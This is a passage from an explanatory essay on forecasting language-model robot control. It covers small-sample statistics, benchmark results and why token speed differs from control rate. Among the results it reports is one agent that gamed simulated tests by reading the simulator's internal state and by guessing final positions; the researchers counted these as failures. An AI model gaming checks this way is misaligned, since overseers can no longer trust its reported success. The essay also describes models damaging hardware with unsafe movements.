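This reply is correct, but if any architecture counts, Astra's speed alone is no longer the right thing to extrapolate, because the best system may call Astra only a few times per task. The date then depends heavily on how fast the lower layer improves, which Robocurve's test doesn't measure. Playground finds that dedicated robot models are still improving at the pace of the past two years, with the leader's odds against π0 doubling about every five months. Since September, the overall leader's odds have doubled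 about every five weeks, mostly because of general-purpose models. A forecaster who counts layered systems can't simply apply the faster rate to the whole robot.

Some experiments make the two sides harder to tell apart. In July 2026, Anthropic reported tests in which language models controlled robots at several levels. At the lowest level, the models commanded motor torques directly. At intermediate levels, they wrote controller code or trained a new controller by reinforcement learning, and at the highest, they gave high-level instructions to a pretrained policy. A newer benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), also lets models prepare software in advance. Each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes.

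If a general-purpose model writes or trains its own controller, the result is a layered system whose lower layer didn't come from a robotics company. The critics would then be right about the architecture, even though the skill came from a general-purpose model, as the optimists claim. If this approach works well, it would probably matter more for a date near 2029 than how fast Astra chooses each movement, because the controller could run quickly after the slow model had finished writing it.

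### Yann LeCun's broader doubt

Most of the critics assume that VLAs and language models are good building blocks and disagree only about how to combine them. But Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argued at an event in Davos in January 2026 that everything from language models to VLAs is fundamentally inadequate for physical intelligence, according to Stellar Moments' account of the conversation, *Yann LeCun* (2026). He thinks the industry's work on language models will not produce a robot that can clear a dinner table.

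LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the robot can compare them before it moves. He favours models that predict an abstract description of the next situation rather than every pixel. A robot about to lift a stack of plates needs to predict whether the top plate will slide, not how the light will fall on it. DreamZero also relies on prediction, but it predicts video, which is the computationally heavy kind of prediction he wants to avoid.

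LeCun also wants planning at several levels, so he agrees with the critics about layers. But if he is right about VLAs, replacing Astra with π0.5 in the lower layer only swaps one inadequate model for another, and Google's system has the same flaw.

He made these remarks about eight months before Astra's release, and events since then count against the strongest version of his claim. GPT-6.2 Astra has tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, and Google's VLA can seal a ziplock bag. Clearing a table is harder than any of these, because it involves dozens of objects, some of them fragile or full of liquid, and leaves little room for a failed grasp. Models still do poorly on difficult work. Playground reports that the best general-purpose model fully finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a RoboDojo benchmark that uses real robots, and that each task it completes takes about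 30 minutes and $115 in tokens.

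## What one successful experiment can show

Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the block, a better record than most robot videos offer, since a video usually shows one success. How much either should influence a forecast depends partly on statistics and partly on how much of the success came from the model rather than the software around it.

### How many attempts it takes

A robot that tries a task once and succeeds has a success rate of 100% so far. Its true rate, the share it would achieve over a very long series of identical attempts, could be far lower. A robot with a true rate of 5% would still succeed on its first attempt one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore put the 95% lower bound after one success in one attempt at 5%, because any true rate below that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. For $n$ successes in $n$ independent attempts, the bound $p$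 solves

$$p^n = 0.05$$

If a robot succeeds in all of 20 attempts, the lower bound on its success rate is 86% at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 attempts without a failure, or 473 with one failure. The same method gives lower and upper bounds for a mix of successes and failures.

| Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
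| 1 of 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 100% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% | 100% |
| Astra with the block, 19 of 20 | 78% | 99.7% |
| Claude Fable with the block, 1 of 20 | 0.3% | 22% |
| Astra with the puzzle piece, 2 of 20 | 2% | 28% |

The ranges for Astra and Claude Fable on the block are far apart, so 20 attempts each were enough to show that Astra was better at this task, but far too few to show that it could be left to do the task unsupervised. A longer test of 299 runs would have cost only $281 and taken about twelve and a half hours, at Robocurve's averages of 94 cents and 2.5 minutes per run.

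More runs would have narrowed the range for that block and that bowl, but they would have given no information about a mug. Twenty attempts at one task still test only one task, and the choice of task can decide the result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran Astra 50 times on each of the 42 simulated tasks in RoboDojo. It succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average, more than any of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. But on a task called "push T", Astra succeeded 60% of the time and the best robot model 0.7%, while on building a tower Astra succeeded 2% of the time and the best robot model 78.7%. An experimenter who had tested only one of these two tasks would have wrongly dismissed either the specialised robot models or Astra.

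### Ten steps in a row

Useful jobs usually consist of several steps, and a failure at any of them can spoil the job. If $n$ independent steps each succeed with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, all ten steps of a ten-step job succeed only about 60% of the time. To raise that to 95%, each step has to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Chaining steps together also magnifies the uncertainty of a small test. The true rate behind 19 successes in 20 could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 99.7%, which puts the chance of completing ten such steps in a row anywhere from 9% to 97%. Robocurve's result therefore can't establish whether the robot would finish a ten-step job rarely or nearly always.

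Real steps are not independent, and the simple formula can be too pessimistic. If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time, but can detect a failure and retry once, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and it completes all ten steps about 97.5% of the time. In one test, Zhang and colleagues shifted each of Astra's movements by a random distance averaging 10 cm, and it still picked up the object in 3 of 8 attempts by correcting itself after each miss. But some failures can't be undone, such as when Astra was building the tower and knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. Its success rate on RoboDojo's long tasks was 8.25%, compared with 30.5% on the tasks that test generalisation, although the long tasks may also be harder in other ways.

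### The run that people see

Astra succeeded with the puzzle piece in 10% of attempts. Somebody who films 20 attempts at that rate has an 88% chance of recording at least one success:

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The video of that success would look much like a video of a robot that never fails. The same thing happens when many people try a new model. If a hundred people each make one attempt at a task on which the robot succeeds 2% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will have a success to post. People rarely post failures, so this can happen without anyone being dishonest. Williams does include all five of Astra's attempts at painting the Golden Gate Bridge, which gives readers a fairer impression than the last one alone.

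In Wenli Xiao's demonstration, Astra copied a task from a video of a person and succeeded on the first try. One success in one attempt gives a lower bound of 5% on the success rate. Larger tests of learning from examples have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example of a task in a different layout and compared 340 attempts with 340 matched attempts without an example. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was a text description.

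Zhou and colleagues found that the benefit of an example depended on what it contained. On five hard tasks, Astra succeeded in 64% of attempts both without an example and with frames from a video. Success rose to 82% when the frames came with the recorded movements of the arm, and to 86% when a written description was added. Xiao's experiment did succeed, but the video may have contributed less than it seemed to. None of these larger tests used a video of a human, so they don't settle how much Xiao's video helped.

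Selection can bias the results of a careful experiment too. The test with shifted movements used eight layouts that Astra had already solved, so its score of 8 out of 8 without interference was guaranteed. A robot that succeeds once in a layout won't succeed there every time, so some of the drop to 3 would probably have occurred even if nobody had shifted the movements.

### One point and no slope

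Robocurve's single measurement can't show a rate of improvement, and a second small test might not either. Suppose the next model fits the puzzle piece in 6 of 20 attempts instead of 2. If the two models were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 12% of the time, so the apparent tripling could be chance.

Even a large test can show a clear difference between two models without establishing a trend that forecasters can extend. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on the full set of RoboDojo tasks, and it succeeded in 0.88% of attempts. Astra's rate was about 25 times higher, but another 25-fold rise would put the success rate above 500%, which is impossible. The comparison does show that a single new model can bring a very large jump, which is a reason for caution about both early and late dates.

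A single success shows that something is possible. If roboticists believe that no language model can place an object by choosing hand positions from camera images, one genuine success proves them wrong, and they should stop planning as if it could not happen. But it shows what the whole set-up can do, including the arm, the cameras, the prompt and the software, rather than the model alone. Sometimes the set-up succeeds without using the skill the task was supposed to test.

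In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the company Andon Labs had language models drive a wheeled robot around an office to deliver butter. In one task, the robot could travel at most four metres per command, so the model had to split a long route into shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five runs, the best score of any model, but the researchers attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even through walls, and the failed attempts made the robot drift round a corner until it happened to be close enough to the kitchen.

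### What belongs to the model

An experimenter can find out how much of a success is due to the model by changing the model and keeping the robot and its software the same, or by doing the reverse. Butter-Bench is an early example of the first method. Sharrock and colleagues chose a robot without an arm so that it would not need a VLA, although it still used standard software for mapping and navigation. People who drove the robot with the same tools succeeded 95% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time.

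The results are convincing evidence of a gap between people and models, but not of how the models rank. Each model had 30 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 12 (40%) and Claude Opus 4.1 completed 11, so first place depended on one run. No model detected that the person waiting for the butter had moved away from the spot marked on the map. The models date from 2025, so the 40% is now mainly of historical interest.

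### Twelve models and several robot bodies

Berman and colleagues made both kinds of comparison in *Claude plays robotics*, Anthropic's July 2026 study. They tested twelve models from five companies, including six versions of Claude. The robot bodies ranged from simulated toys, such as a pendulum and a hopping leg, to a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a Franka Panda arm with seven. They also ran some informal tests on a real Go2.

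The researchers did not test every body at every level of control, from motor torques up to commands for a pretrained policy. Most combinations of model, body and method had 35 attempts. The main tests with the arm had 200, five at each of 40 tasks.

One of the toys was a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that no model could have seen it in training. The model moves two flippers to try to keep a ball in the air. On this game and the pendulum, old and new Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts, apart from Claude Mythos Preview on the pendulum. The newer models pulled ahead on later attempts, after seeing how their earlier attempts had failed. Comparing best attempts would therefore show much clearer progress between model generations than comparing first attempts. The best attempt may be the relevant one for a robot that can practise on an object that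 won't break.

The legged robots were much harder. No model got the humanoid up from the floor, although the researchers paused the simulator while each model generated its output. Several models wrote Python programs that kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. But when the researchers varied the Go2's starting position, including starts on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

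A pretrained walking controller kept the Go2 upright, so the models only had to steer it. On eleven navigation tasks scored from 0 to 100, Mythos Preview averaged 54 with its best settings. It could complete simple courses but did badly when it had to remember where it was. All the models did better when they were given the robot's heading in degrees. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever completed a long course that they had to plan in advance from a map, even after twenty practice runs.

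Every model failed to steer the real Go2 once round the office. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and kept driving the robot at the door until somebody stopped it. Opus 4.6 wrongly placed a small bin safely to one side of the robot's path and walked the robot into it. The robot's leg caught the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

### The arm, the cursor and the VLA

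The test most like Robocurve's used the arm for kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove. The model received images of the scene and force readings from the gripper, but no object coordinates, and chose how the hand should move next. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with Mythos Preview doing best at 11 successes in 200 attempts.

Newer models often got further before they failed. Compared with Opus 4 and 4.1, Opus 4.6 was much more likely to reach, touch and grasp the right object. It also touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview, but finished fewer tasks because it made more mistakes. A forecaster who compared the two models by their grasps would have wrongly expected Opus 4.6 to do more useful work.

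Berman and colleagues added a red X to the picture from the gripper's camera. The model could move this cursor to any point and get the name and distance of the object there. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's successes rose from 3 to 16 in 50 attempts (6% to 32%), although its arm and its knowledge of kitchens were unchanged. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects conveyed similar information but made hardly any difference. The model apparently had difficulty using spatial information spread over a whole image, and did much better when it could get one distance at a time.

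In another test, the VLA MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. All the language models did far better this way than on their own. But every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone on the 40 standard tasks, so the language models' contribution there was negative. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often. Anyone who saw only the language models' scores with and without MolmoAct's help would have credited them with a new skill.

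The result changed on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The older Claude models followed MolmoAct about as often as they had on familiar tasks, so they evidently couldn't detect when it was wrong. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the exact scores mean little. But MolmoAct had failed on its own, so the successes must have depended on the language model. Which part of a layered system accounts for a success therefore depends on whether the task resembles the VLA's training.

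### Help from the people who wrote the functions

A model that controls a robot by writing code can also get help from ready-made functions, which is easy to overlook. Earlier systems often included such functions, among them one that stacked objects in a given order. When a robot stacks blocks by calling that function, whoever wrote it has already solved much of the task.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of help by removing it in stages. Twelve models, among them Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, inserting a peg and passing an object from one arm to the other. At the easiest level, the models had the objects' exact positions and functions that combined perception, geometry and movement. At the hardest, they had only camera data and basic functions, such as one for IK, with no examples of how to use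 them. Average success fell at every stage. Seven of the researchers wrote programs for the same tasks and reached 88.5% success. No model matched that when it had to write a single program with the basic functions.

With more attempts, the models made up for much of the missing help. Fu and colleagues built CaP-Agent0, a system that runs a program, receives a written description of what changed in the scene, and then writes another program. It also uses nine functions taken from the models' own successful code. CaP-Agent0 equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, although the human programs got only one attempt. The models did worse when shown raw images after each attempt than when shown only the program's text output.

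The same study tested how much VLAs' success depends on familiar conditions. The researchers modified LIBERO by swapping the positions of objects or changing which object the robot should move. The VLAs OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on this version. The newer π0.5 succeeded 17 to 38% of the time when objects were swapped, but at most 1% of the time when the instruction changed. CaP-Agent0 managed 12 to 26% with swapped objects and 14 to 18% with changed instructions. These scores are poor, but they show why a VLA's success on its training tasks shouldn't count as a general skill either.

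### Perfect information and unlimited tries

*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) reports much higher success rates. Its system, FAEA, combines Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's standard software for coding agents. FAEA solved 84.9% of the tasks on LIBERO, 85.7% on ManiSkill3 and 96% on MetaWorld, all in simulation and without robot demonstrations. Berman and colleagues also tested Opus 4.5, and none of their models had a success rate above 5.5% on LIBERO when moving the robot's hand directly.

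Two features of the set-up probably account for most of this difference. FAEA had privileged state access, so the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. It could also retry, writing a program, running it, learning whether the task had succeeded, and then writing a better one. In one task it had to put a bowl on a cabinet. After the first failure, it found from the coordinates that the gripper had pushed the bowl nearly five centimetres before closing. It concluded that the hand should come straight down, and succeeded on the fifth attempt.

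The 84.9% figure is the share of tasks for which FAEA eventually found a program that worked, which is impressive debugging. A success on the twentieth try counts as much as one on the first, and the hardest ManiSkill3 tasks took 25.6 tries on average. With a limit of ten tries, the figure for LIBERO was 70.6%. Tsui and colleagues then let FAEA return to 35 failed tasks without a limit, and it solved 17 of them.

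They suggest using it to produce training data in a simulator, where extra tries only take more time and compute. In a kitchen, a robot that needs four tries may break a glass.

FAEA also took some shortcuts. In one MetaWorld task it read the simulator's internal state, and in another it tried final positions until one worked. The researchers counted both as failures. Even with perfect information and unlimited tries, it never inserted a peg in a hole on ManiSkill3. More attempts therefore don't always lead to success when the odds are low, and the peg task is much like Robocurve's puzzle piece task.

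### Results with Astra

The lowest of these figures, 5.5%, is no longer a good estimate of what a general-purpose model can do with a robot arm. Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on four demanding tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a variant of LIBERO with changes to things like lighting, layout and camera angle. With ordinary camera images and no examples, Astra succeeded in 47.5% of 40 attempts. The tasks and software differed from Anthropic's, so the two results can't be compared exactly.

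| Study | Model | What the model had | Success on LIBERO-based tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues | Mythos Preview | images, gripper forces | 5.5% |
| Berman and colleagues, ten tasks | Mythos Preview | the same, with a cursor | 32% |
| Tsui and colleagues | Opus 4.5 | exact positions, repeated tries | 84.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, four hard tasks | Astra | images | 47.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 40 tasks | Astra | images, camera parameters, examples | 83.5% |

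Zhou and colleagues also gave Astra a tool much like Anthropic's cursor, which returned the exact 3D position of any point in the image. Success rose from 47.5% to 60%, or from 19 to 24 of 40 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview's success rate had risen more than fivefold with the cursor, so Astra seems to depend less on this kind of help. This is presumably because it can judge distances better from the images. If so, a larger share of its success comes from the model rather than the tool.

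Astra's success rate varies widely by task, which its average across easy and hard tasks does not show. On a new set of tasks that require exact alignment and coordinated turning, it succeeded 11.1% of the time. On real robots, it succeeded in 40% of attempts overall. It was reliable at simple picking and placing but failed every attempt at some of the more constrained tasks.

Humanoid results have also improved since July, but with the help of pretrained controllers. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Astra did better than the baseline methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks when it gave commands to a whole-body controller. This is evidence about Astra's decisions, but it doesn't show that Astra can get a humanoid off the floor by controlling its joints, which no model in Anthropic's tests could do.

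### The block and the inverse kinematics

Critics objected that IK software handled much of Robocurve's block task. On RoboDojo, Zhang and colleagues gave three language models the same IK software. They left out functions such as "pick" and "place" because these would have solved part of the task. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of attempts, DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% and Astra in 22.48%. The software was necessary for all three, but it can't explain why Astra succeeded so much more often. Robocurve's comparison with Claude suggests the same about the block task.

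IK is also a modest form of help. Fu and colleagues class it among the basic functions, which were available at the level where their models did worst. Astra had to find the block in the images and decide where to send the hand, and Robocurve's 19 successes are evidence that it can do both.

Abilities that putting a block in a bowl hardly tests, such as precise placement, are at least as important for forecasting a date. In three examples from Zhou and colleagues, Astra's depth estimates were off by 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres on average. A robot can release a block two centimetres from the middle of a bowl and still succeed, but the same error would make it miss a puzzle slot.

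Astra's failures aren't entirely due to the model either. On a set of simulated tasks that depend on touch, it succeeded 14% of the time with images alone and 50% when it also received the contact forces as written numbers. If Robocurve's Astra had only the three camera views that Huxiu describes, it was trying to fit the puzzle piece without touch, and its two successes in 20 may underestimate what it could do with a force sensor. The arm would still need fast low-level control to keep the force safe between Astra's commands.

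Robocurve's figures also don't show how serious a failure is. A block that misses the bowl and an arm driven into the table each count as one failure in 20. Zhang and colleagues tried to repeat their evaluation on real robots but had to stop because Astra kept commanding unreasonable or unsafe movements and damaged some of the hardware.

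## Why tokens per second are not control steps per second

Critics say the 2029 forecast converts token speed directly into robot speed. That conversion is valid only if nothing besides generating tokens takes time and every token produces the same amount of movement. Neither is true, though the error matters little for some robots.

### The time for one decision

Before a robot can act on a new camera image, the image has to reach the model. The model then has to read it, along with the rest of its input, and write out any working and the command itself. The time for one decision is therefore

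$$T = t_{\text{delay}} + t_{\text{read}} + \frac{n_{\text{think}} + n_{\text{command}}}{r}$$

Here $t_{\text{delay}}$ is the camera and network delay, and $t_{\text{read}}$ is the time the model takes to read its input. The two $n$s are the numbers of thinking tokens and command tokens, and $r$ is the number of tokens per second in this robot's own stream. If the model starts each decision after finishing the last, it makes $1/T$ decisions per second. The robot can't get feedback through the model at a higher rate than that, however fast its joint servos run.

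The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the camera, the network and the reading take 0.7 seconds together, and a command takes 40 tokens.

| Token rate of one stream | Thinking tokens | Time per decision | Decision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per second | 300 | 4.1 s | 0.24 Hz |
| 1,000 per second | 300 | 1.04 s | 0.96 Hz |
| 10,000 per second | 300 | 0.73 s | 1.4 Hz |
| infinite | 300 | 0.7 s | 1.4 Hz |
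| 100 per second | 0 | 1.1 s | 0.91 Hz |
| 1,000 per second | 3,000 | 3.74 s | 0.27 Hz |

Generating tokens ten times faster lets the robot make decisions about four times as often. Another tenfold increase raises the decision rate by only about 40%, and further increases add almost nothing. At 100 tokens per second, removing the thinking tokens helps nearly as much as the first tenfold increase. If a newer model generates tokens ten times faster but also uses ten times as many thinking tokens, almost all of the gain disappears.

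The arm also needs time to move. Suppose a job takes ten moves of two seconds each, and the model waits for each move to finish before it starts on the next. At 100 tokens per second, the job takes 61 seconds. At 1,000, it takes 30 seconds, rather than the six a forecaster would expect from dividing the original time by ten. Even if generating tokens took no time, the job would still take 27 seconds.

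Real models can be much slower than this example. In rough timings from Berman and colleagues' logs, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn at high reasoning settings, and sometimes up to three minutes. Without reasoning, most text-only turns took 2 to 8 seconds. Adding one or two images usually raised that to 5 to 15 seconds, even though images don't require a longer command.

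The model's reasoning before each action may be the easiest part to cut. In the same study, extra reasoning made no major difference to how well the Claude models controlled the arm, though it had a significant effect on Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview benefited from it when steering a four-legged robot. For some models and tasks, cutting the reasoning could let a robot make decisions several times as often at the same token rate. A forecast based only on token speed would miss that improvement, so its date could be too late as well as too early.

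### How much of the wait is reading

Robot control usually involves a long input and a short output. The input contains the instruction, a description of the robot, the camera images and often a history of earlier moves, while the output may be a single line. *TIMELYLLM* (Ling, Chen and Zhong, 2024) timed such a request on a consumer graphics card, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The input was 2,884 tokens and the output was 15. The first output token took 328 milliseconds because the model had to process the whole input first. Each later token took about 22 milliseconds, and the whole request took 614 milliseconds.

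If the last 14 tokens had taken no time to generate, the request would still have taken 331 milliseconds, and the decision rate would have less than doubled. The absolute speeds are two years old, but the imbalance between input and output remains.

A server can avoid rereading some earlier input by storing its intermediate results in a cache. Ling and colleagues found that reloading the stored results for one robot request took 9.5 milliseconds, compared with 133 milliseconds to recompute them. With a good cache, the server mainly has to read the newest images.

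Caching also makes published token counts easy to misread. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, about 98% of the tokens Astra used were cached input. On one set of simulated kitchen tasks, an episode used about a million tokens and took nearly an hour of inference and tool use. If the 98% holds for those tasks too, Astra wrote at most about 20,000 tokens per episode. The AI newsletter Latent Space measured Astra's speed at 33 tokens per second, and at that rate 20,000 tokens take about ten minutes. Writing ten times faster would save at most about nine minutes of the hour. The estimate is crude because the 98% is an average over many kinds of task, but it suggests that most of the time went to something other than writing.

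Prices support the same conclusion. Latent Space calculated that, at the top rate of $50 per million tokens, Astra costs about $6 an hour if it writes without stopping. Robocurve's runs with the block cost about $23 an hour. Unless the $23 figure is far too high, most of that money probably went on input.

### A fast server with slow streams

The token rate in the formula is for a single stream. Companies that run models often quote the total for a server, which can be dozens of times higher because the server batches many streams together.

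To write one token, a server has to move all of the model's parameters from memory to its processors. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates how long this takes for a Llama 3 model with 69 billion parameters on two NVIDIA H100 processors. The parameters fill 69 gigabytes and the memory can deliver 6.7 terabytes a second, so moving them takes about 10 milliseconds. With one user, each move produces one token, but the server can use the same parameters for many users before it moves them again. Each extra user adds only a quarter of a gigabyte of data, the stored results of that user's conversation.

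The row for 64 users below gives the article's own result. The other two apply its method to different numbers of users.

| Users at once | Time per step | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per second, whole server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 ms | 96 | 96 |
| 64 | 12.75 ms | 78 | 5,018 |
| 128 | 15.2 ms | 66 | 8,450 |

Going from one user to 64 raises the server's total throughput about fiftyfold but slows each user's stream by about a fifth, so a robot sharing the server gets its commands slightly later than it would alone. With the 340 tokens and 0.7 seconds from the earlier example, each decision would take 5 seconds on the busy server. Using the server's total of 5,018 tokens per second in the formula would wrongly give 0.77 seconds.

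These are theoretical limits, and most real systems in the article's comparison reach 20 to 50% of them. But the measurements also show the trade-off between total throughput and individual speed.

A robot can't speed up a command by taking over all 64 streams, because each token depends on the ones before it. A single stream does speed up with faster memory, a model with fewer active parameters, or speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one step. These improvements are the relevant ones for forecasting how quickly one robot will respond. The server's total tokens per second still affects how many robots a data centre can serve and what each one costs, so it matters for Isola's picture of a general-purpose model controlling robots everywhere.

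The order in which a server handles requests also matters. Most serving software works first come, first served, so a robot that has just detected a person walking towards it may wait behind a robot planning its next hour. Ling and colleagues built a system that pauses generation as soon as a robot has a command it can carry out. While that robot moves, the server handles more urgent requests, then returns to the unfinished plan. Compared with vLLM, a widely used serving program, this cut the time robots spent waiting by 84% without making the model any faster.

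### Eighty-three commands a second

The gap between token speed and control speed is widest for robots that have to balance. Berman and colleagues estimated that a legged robot's joints need commands at about 83 Hz. Language models without reasoning produce commands at 0.2 to 0.4 Hz, so the robot needs between 200 and 400 commands in the time the model takes to produce one. A turn with images appears from the study's logs to take 5 to 15 seconds, which would raise the number to between 400 and 1,200.

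At 83 Hz, all of $T$ has to fit into 12 milliseconds. If the torque for each of the Go2's 12 joints takes four tokens to write, a command is 48 tokens, and a single stream would have to run at 4,000 tokens per second. That is around a hundred times Astra's speed, and it leaves no time for thinking, reading the sensors or the network. Light in an optical fibre covers about 2,400 kilometres in 12 milliseconds, so to allow for the round trip, the data centre would have to be within 1,200 kilometres of the robot even if every computer were infinitely fast. A higher token rate alone cannot get a cloud model that thinks before every torque to 83 Hz.

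Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between calls, which in effect set $T$ to zero. Their simulated physics ran at 10 to 125 steps a second, far too fast for any of the models, so without the pause they could not have told good commands from bad ones. They also expected inference to keep getting faster and wanted to know what the models could do once it had.

The resulting scores approximate an upper limit on real-time performance, so the failures are more useful for forecasting than the successes. No model got the humanoid off the floor even without a time limit, so generating tokens faster would not have been enough for that task.

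*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports tests of Astra on the RoboDojo benchmark, whose standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement per task. Astra's computing took 55 minutes on average, roughly 40 to 400 times as long as the movement allowed. The simulator paused while Astra computed, so this time did not count against its score.

Some benchmarks instead move the simulated clock forward by a fixed amount for every token the model generates. This makes results easy to reproduce, because a busy server can't change them. But the benchmark's designers choose the conversion from tokens to time, and it leaves out network delays and everything else a real robot has to wait for.

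The same researchers also tested Astra in a simulated kitchen that kept running while it made decisions. Astra watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn the burner off once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, but the burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. The decision accounted for less than a tenth of the delay, so making it instantaneous might not have saved the egg.

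### An arm that can wait

Defenders of the forecast can rightly reply that the block is not an egg and that a bench-mounted arm doesn't have to keep its balance. If the block stays where it is, a decision rate of 0.04 Hz produces the same movements as a rate of 4 Hz, only later.

For this reason, Berman and colleagues did not pause the simulator in their manipulation tests, so the arm's scores, unlike those of the legged robots, already include the models' delays. Robocurve used a real arm and could not pause anything, so Astra achieved its 19 successes with the block despite all the network delay and thinking time.

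Some customers don't need a fast arm. If a laboratory wants an arm to move forty sample trays overnight, and each tray takes 2.5 minutes, as long as Robocurve's block, the arm finishes in 100 minutes. A packing line that needs an item every five seconds could not use the same arm. Generating tokens faster would bring the arm closer to that pace, but the other delays and the arm's movement would still limit its speed.

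Waiting can also strain the hardware, because motors can heat up during long trials. In the real-robot trials in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the finger joints of one robot hand stalled under load during repeated attempts to grasp an object. The attempt stopped when the hand reached 62 °C, a limit Astra had set for itself. On another robot, an overheating torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. A faster model would have put less strain on the hardware, though stalled fingers can overheat under a fast model too.

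### How much movement one command carries

How much movement each token produces depends on the interface, the kind of command the robot accepts. A joint torque is valid for a few milliseconds. A hand position can keep an arm moving for a second or two, and a named skill such as "pick up the red block" can do so for much longer. The lengths and durations in the table below are illustrative.

| Interface | Tokens per command | Movement per command | Tokens needed per second of movement | The same, with 300 thinking tokens per command |
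|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torques, 12 joints | 48 | 0.012 s | 4,000 | 29,000 |
| Hand position | 40 | 2 s | 20 | 170 |
| Named skill | 10 | 10 s | 1 | 31 |

A token rate alone doesn't determine a control rate, which also depends on what the model outputs and how much it reasons first. A model that writes 40 tokens per second is a hundred times too slow to write the torques. The same model can write hand positions twice as fast as the arm uses them if it doesn't reason first, and it can supply named skills fast enough even with 300 tokens of reasoning before each one.

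In the command format that Zhou and colleagues used, Astra wrote nine numbers per arm for each hand movement, one of which capped the number of controller steps. The controller then divided the movement into small increments. A twenty-centimetre movement takes as many numbers as a two-centimetre one, so the tokens per centimetre differ tenfold within the same interface.

The two simulated walking runs with Astra, each of 250 calls, show a similar difference. The one that Huxiu describes produced 0.02 seconds of walking per call, and the one in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* produced 0.12 seconds, six times as much, though the robots and controllers differed. Even in the second run, each call took nearly 40 seconds, so Astra would have had to be about 330 times faster to keep up with the robot.

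With a named skill, the model can easily write faster than the robot moves. Ling and colleagues give the example of a drone that may need several seconds to carry out a command of a few tokens. GPT-4o was already writing close to 100 tokens per second in 2024, so it could have finished a long flight plan before the drone had completed the first leg. The commands need so few tokens because other software handles most of the robot's control. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that without this software, a model has to combine dozens of lines of code to do what a single function call did before.

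An interface that uses fewer tokens doesn't always make the robot better. In one comparison on RoboDojo, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra used 2.56 million tokens with target positions for the hand and succeeded 15.6% of the time. With joint angles it used 1.12 million tokens, but success fell to 9.7%. With commands that gave a direction and a distance, it succeeded 18.1% of the time and used about a quarter fewer tokens than with target positions. Astra seems to be better at choosing where a hand should go than at calculating the joint angles that would put it there, which inverse kinematics software can do almost instantly.

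The conversion from token rate to control rate that critics object to is most accurate for a model like RT-2, Google's early VLA, which represented robot actions directly as tokens. If such a model writes the same number of tokens for every command, does no thinking and has its own chips next to the robot, doubling its token rate nearly doubles its control rate. The increase is less than double because the model also spends time reading images. Astra, by contrast, thinks for a variable time, shares servers with other customers and reaches the robot over the internet.

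If the model sends an action chunk or calls a ten-second skill, the robot moves for longer on the same number of tokens, but the model gets only one observation per chunk or skill. Until the next observation, only the software running the skill can react to a slip.

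## How slow models drive fast robots

A VLA that takes a tenth of a second per run can still command a robot 50 times a second, because each run produces many commands. General-purpose models take seconds or longer, so they more often write a program that controls the robot without them. Both methods raise the control rate, but they have very different effects on the feedback rate, which limits how quickly the robot can react.

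### Action chunks

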